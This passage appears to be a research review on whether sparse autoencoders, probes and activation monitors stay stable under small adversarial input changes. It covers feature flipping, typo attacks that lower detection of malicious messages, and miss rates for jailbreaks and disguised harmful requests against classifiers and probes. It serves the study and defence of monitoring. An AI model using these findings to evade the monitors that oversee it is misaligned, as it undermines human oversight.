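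For Gemma 2 9B and a set of harmful requests, untargeted changes reduced the overlap with the original set of directions to about 20–30%. Targeted changes nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text's directions, from a starting value below 30%. The researchers could switch more than 60% of the single directions they selected, and about 90% when the aim was to turn one off. The search consistently failed to turn on the directions that were least active for a text, probably because many of these never activate. Other models and datasets gave similar results.

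As a baseline, replacing one word with an ordinary synonym left an overlap of 66% to 73% and never switched any of the selected single directions. Harmless rewording could therefore account for roughly 30 percentage points of the lost overlap, and the adversarial search added another 40 to 50.

The overlap also weights weak and strong directions equally. Suppose an SAE activates 100 directions, and the 70 weakest contribute 10% of the total strength. If those 70 are replaced by others, the overlap drops to 30%, even though the directions that contributed 90% of the strength remain active. Weak directions can't fully explain the drops in overlap, however, because in one published example only two of the five strongest directions kept their places.

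### Did the model itself change?

Li and colleagues conclude that their one-token changes barely affected the models' own activations. They trained linear probes to detect a broad property of each text, such as whether a request was harmful or a review positive. After the changes, the probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often, and in several cases no more often. The models' summaries of the altered texts sometimes differed from their summaries of the originals but rarely mentioned the new token.

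This shows that the broad topic survived, but not that the activation stayed nearly the same, since an activation can move a long way without changing a probe's output. The search targeted the SAE, and one that targeted the probe might have changed the probe's output too.

*Latent Undertow* reports that a typo that replaced one token with another rotated the activation at that token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, moving it by 73% to 94% of its length. Rounding, by comparison, moves an activation by about 1% of its length. Ten tokens after the typo, at the end of the user's message, the activation was still rotated by 4.7 degrees, which moved it by 8% of its length. Changing a final question mark to a period rotated the activation at the end of the message by 7.9 degrees.

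The SAE tests measured the activation at the end of a short fixed phrase that followed the text, so the disturbance had probably faded by then. Interpreting the results depends on how much of it was left. A 75% loss of overlap means that the SAE greatly amplifies the change if the activation moved by 1%, but the loss is roughly in proportion if the activation moved by 50%.

### Why sparse codes can be unstable

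There are theoretical reasons to expect some amplification. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, treat an SAE as a fast approximation to an inverse problem. Given an activation x and a matrix D whose columns are the SAE's directions, the ideal code h minimizes

½‖x − Dh‖² + λ‖h‖₁,

where the last term sums the absolute values of the weights in h and so favors sparse codes. The problem becomes ill-conditioned when directions that are active together are nearly parallel.

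Suppose two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.99. The singular values of the matrix they form are 1.41 and 0.1, so a change of length 0.01 in the activation can change the code by 0.1. Chaudhry and colleagues add a penalty on the squared length of the code, as in Tikhonov regularization. With a coefficient of 0.05, the amplification along the weak direction falls from 10 to 0.9. But the penalty also shrinks real differences between the two features' weights to 9% of their true size, so the SAE can hardly distinguish the features.

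A real SAE multiplies each activation by a matrix and applies a threshold rather than solving this problem each time, so the instability mainly makes a good encoder harder to train. On artificial data with very similar directions, the new design left about 41% of its directions unused, compared with over 95% for a common alternative.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) addresses a different instability, in which retraining an SAE is likely to produce different directions. The directions in their SAE approximately satisfy a compressed-sensing condition under which different sparse codes produce clearly different activations. In *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on texts with 30% of the tokens masked. Probes on the resulting codes scored 1.5 to 2.4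 points higher on eight unfamiliar datasets, but still did worse than probes on the raw activations. Neither this study nor that of Chaudhry and colleagues tested adversarial texts.

Training can also target the margin directly. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) does this for networks that classify inputs through a layer of named concepts, by penalizing concepts that a small change could alter. Beyond a certain penalty strength, the relative size of the change needed to alter a concept rose from about 2 to more than 10 million. Such a large value could mean that the concept scores hardly respond to the input, which would make them useless despite their stability.

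In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) replaced the activations at one layer with their SAE reconstructions while the model was running. Across six models, the median success rate of adversarial prompts fell from 55% to 19% for one kind of automated search and from 19% to 10% for another. This might seem to contradict the fragility results. However, the paper is inconsistent about whether the search targeted the modified models or only the originals, so it is unclear whether these figures show how well the defense would hold up against attacks designed for it.

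The two sets of results are compatible because Saiyed and colleagues measured the model's outputs, whereas Li and colleagues measured which directions were active. If an SAE swaps one direction for a nearly parallel one, its list of active concepts changes but the reconstruction hardly changes.

Combining many directions also seems to give steadier readings than using a few. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) trained small networks to label the topic of each token from up to 1,500 SAE features across ten layers of Gemma 3 models. When they inserted asides, removed topics or reordered sections, the classification score fell by at most 5 points out of 100. These edits weren't adversarial, so this test is closer to the synonym test than to the search.

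### Do probes resist attack better than text classifiers?

The workshop paper *Activation Monitoring* found that simple probes were more robust to adversarial pressure than text classifiers, whatever level of access the attacker had. The two kinds of monitor also made uncorrelated errors. If each misses 20% of attacks independently, 4% of attacks evade both. An attacker who targets both monitors at once could make their errors coincide more often.

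The results of the Gemini experiments are less uniform. In one test, Kramár and colleagues applied publicly known jailbreak methods to requests for help with cyberattacks. In a second test, Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised the requests, and an automated check confirmed that the responses were still harmful.

| Classifier | Missed, known jailbreaks | Missed, disguised requests | False alarms, harmless security conversations |
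|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 20.7% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 10.6% | 41.8% | 14.8% |
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 70.5% | 47.6% | 8.2% |
| Rolling attention probe | 2.4% | 42.5% | 11.5% |
| Rolling attention probe with MultiMax scoring | 3.6% | 23.0% | 11.5% |
| Attention probe with MultiMax scoring | 0.8% | 3.9% | 70.5% |

The rolling attention probe missed far fewer known jailbreaks than Gemini 2.5 Flash but twice as many disguised requests. The simple average did badly on both. The probe in the bottom row caught almost everything but also flagged most harmless conversations about security. The probe's design therefore matters more than whether the monitor reads activations or text.

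Neither test searched for the prompts that would most reduce a particular probe's score. Optimization aimed at a monitor can change its reading, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defense. *Latent Undertow* cites a study in which targeted spelling changes to harmful words lowered the accuracy of probes on four language models from about 95% to about 80%.

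### Three explanations for a changed reading

When an altered text changes a reading, the text's meaning may have changed too, in which case the reader could be right. The meaning may also be the same while the model represents the text very differently. Or the activation may have changed little, and the reader was badly fitted or had a small margin. The reader is at fault only in this last case. Theoretical certificates don't show which explanation applies, because they bound the worst case without explaining a particular failure.

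Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate an SAE feature. To check whether the new texts kept the same meaning, human raters judged 62 that had failed to activate their feature. They found 79% indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate their feature. Of 1,347 easily interpreted features, only 82 responded to half or fewer of the similar texts. On average, features in wider SAEs responded to a smaller share of them.

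A change in meaning can't explain most of these failures. One known cause is that a general SAE feature such as "math" can fail to activate because a narrower one such as "algebra" activates instead. But Tian and colleagues didn't compare the activations, so they can't rule out that in other cases the model itself represents the new texts differently.

Retraining the probe on altered messages helps separate the two remaining explanations. In *Latent Undertow*, a probe caught 97.4% of malicious messages at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only 85.4% after an average of 3.3 small typing changes per message. A language model judged that the user's intent was unchanged in 94.6% of the pairs it compared. Training the probe on altered messages reduced the loss from 12 points to 3.7, so about two-thirds of it came from how the probe was fitted. Reading the activation a few tokens later reduced the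 loss to 0.6 points, which suggests that most of the rest came from a local disturbance in the representation.

Another useful comparison keeps the type of reader fixed and changes the model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found that SAEs reconstruct the activations of image models more accurately when the models are more robust to attack. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) measured a 2.65% lower reconstruction error after adversarial training. The model therefore affects how well an SAE fits, but neither study measured whether the SAE's readings became more stable.

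Comparing layers can show where a change arises. In a preliminary experiment, researchers altered a photograph of a lemon until an image classifier labeled it a tomato. In the last layer, a probe for round shapes became active and a probe for oval shapes became inactive. The round-shape probe barely changed in the first and middle layers. Because the classifier's label also changed, the last-layer probes may have described its internal state correctly. But the shape probes were less accurate in early layers, so their stability there is weak evidence that the early representation was unaffected.

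| Study | Check on meaning | Distance the activation moved | Check on the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | One-token limit; topic probes | Not reported | Synonym baseline |
| Tian and colleagues | Human raters | Not reported | None |
| *Latent Undertow* | Language model as judge | 43–56° at the changed token | Retrained probe; later reading position |

*Latent Undertow* comes closest to separating the explanations, but its typing errors were not adversarially chosen, and it measured the distances and the probe's losses on different sets of texts. For each adversarial text, researchers would need to record the judged meaning, how far the activation moved and how much the reading changed. They could then move the original activation the same distance in random directions. If the reading changed about as much as it did under the attack, the distance alone would be enough to explain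 the change. If it hardly changed, the attack must have moved the activation in a direction to which the reader is unusually sensitive.
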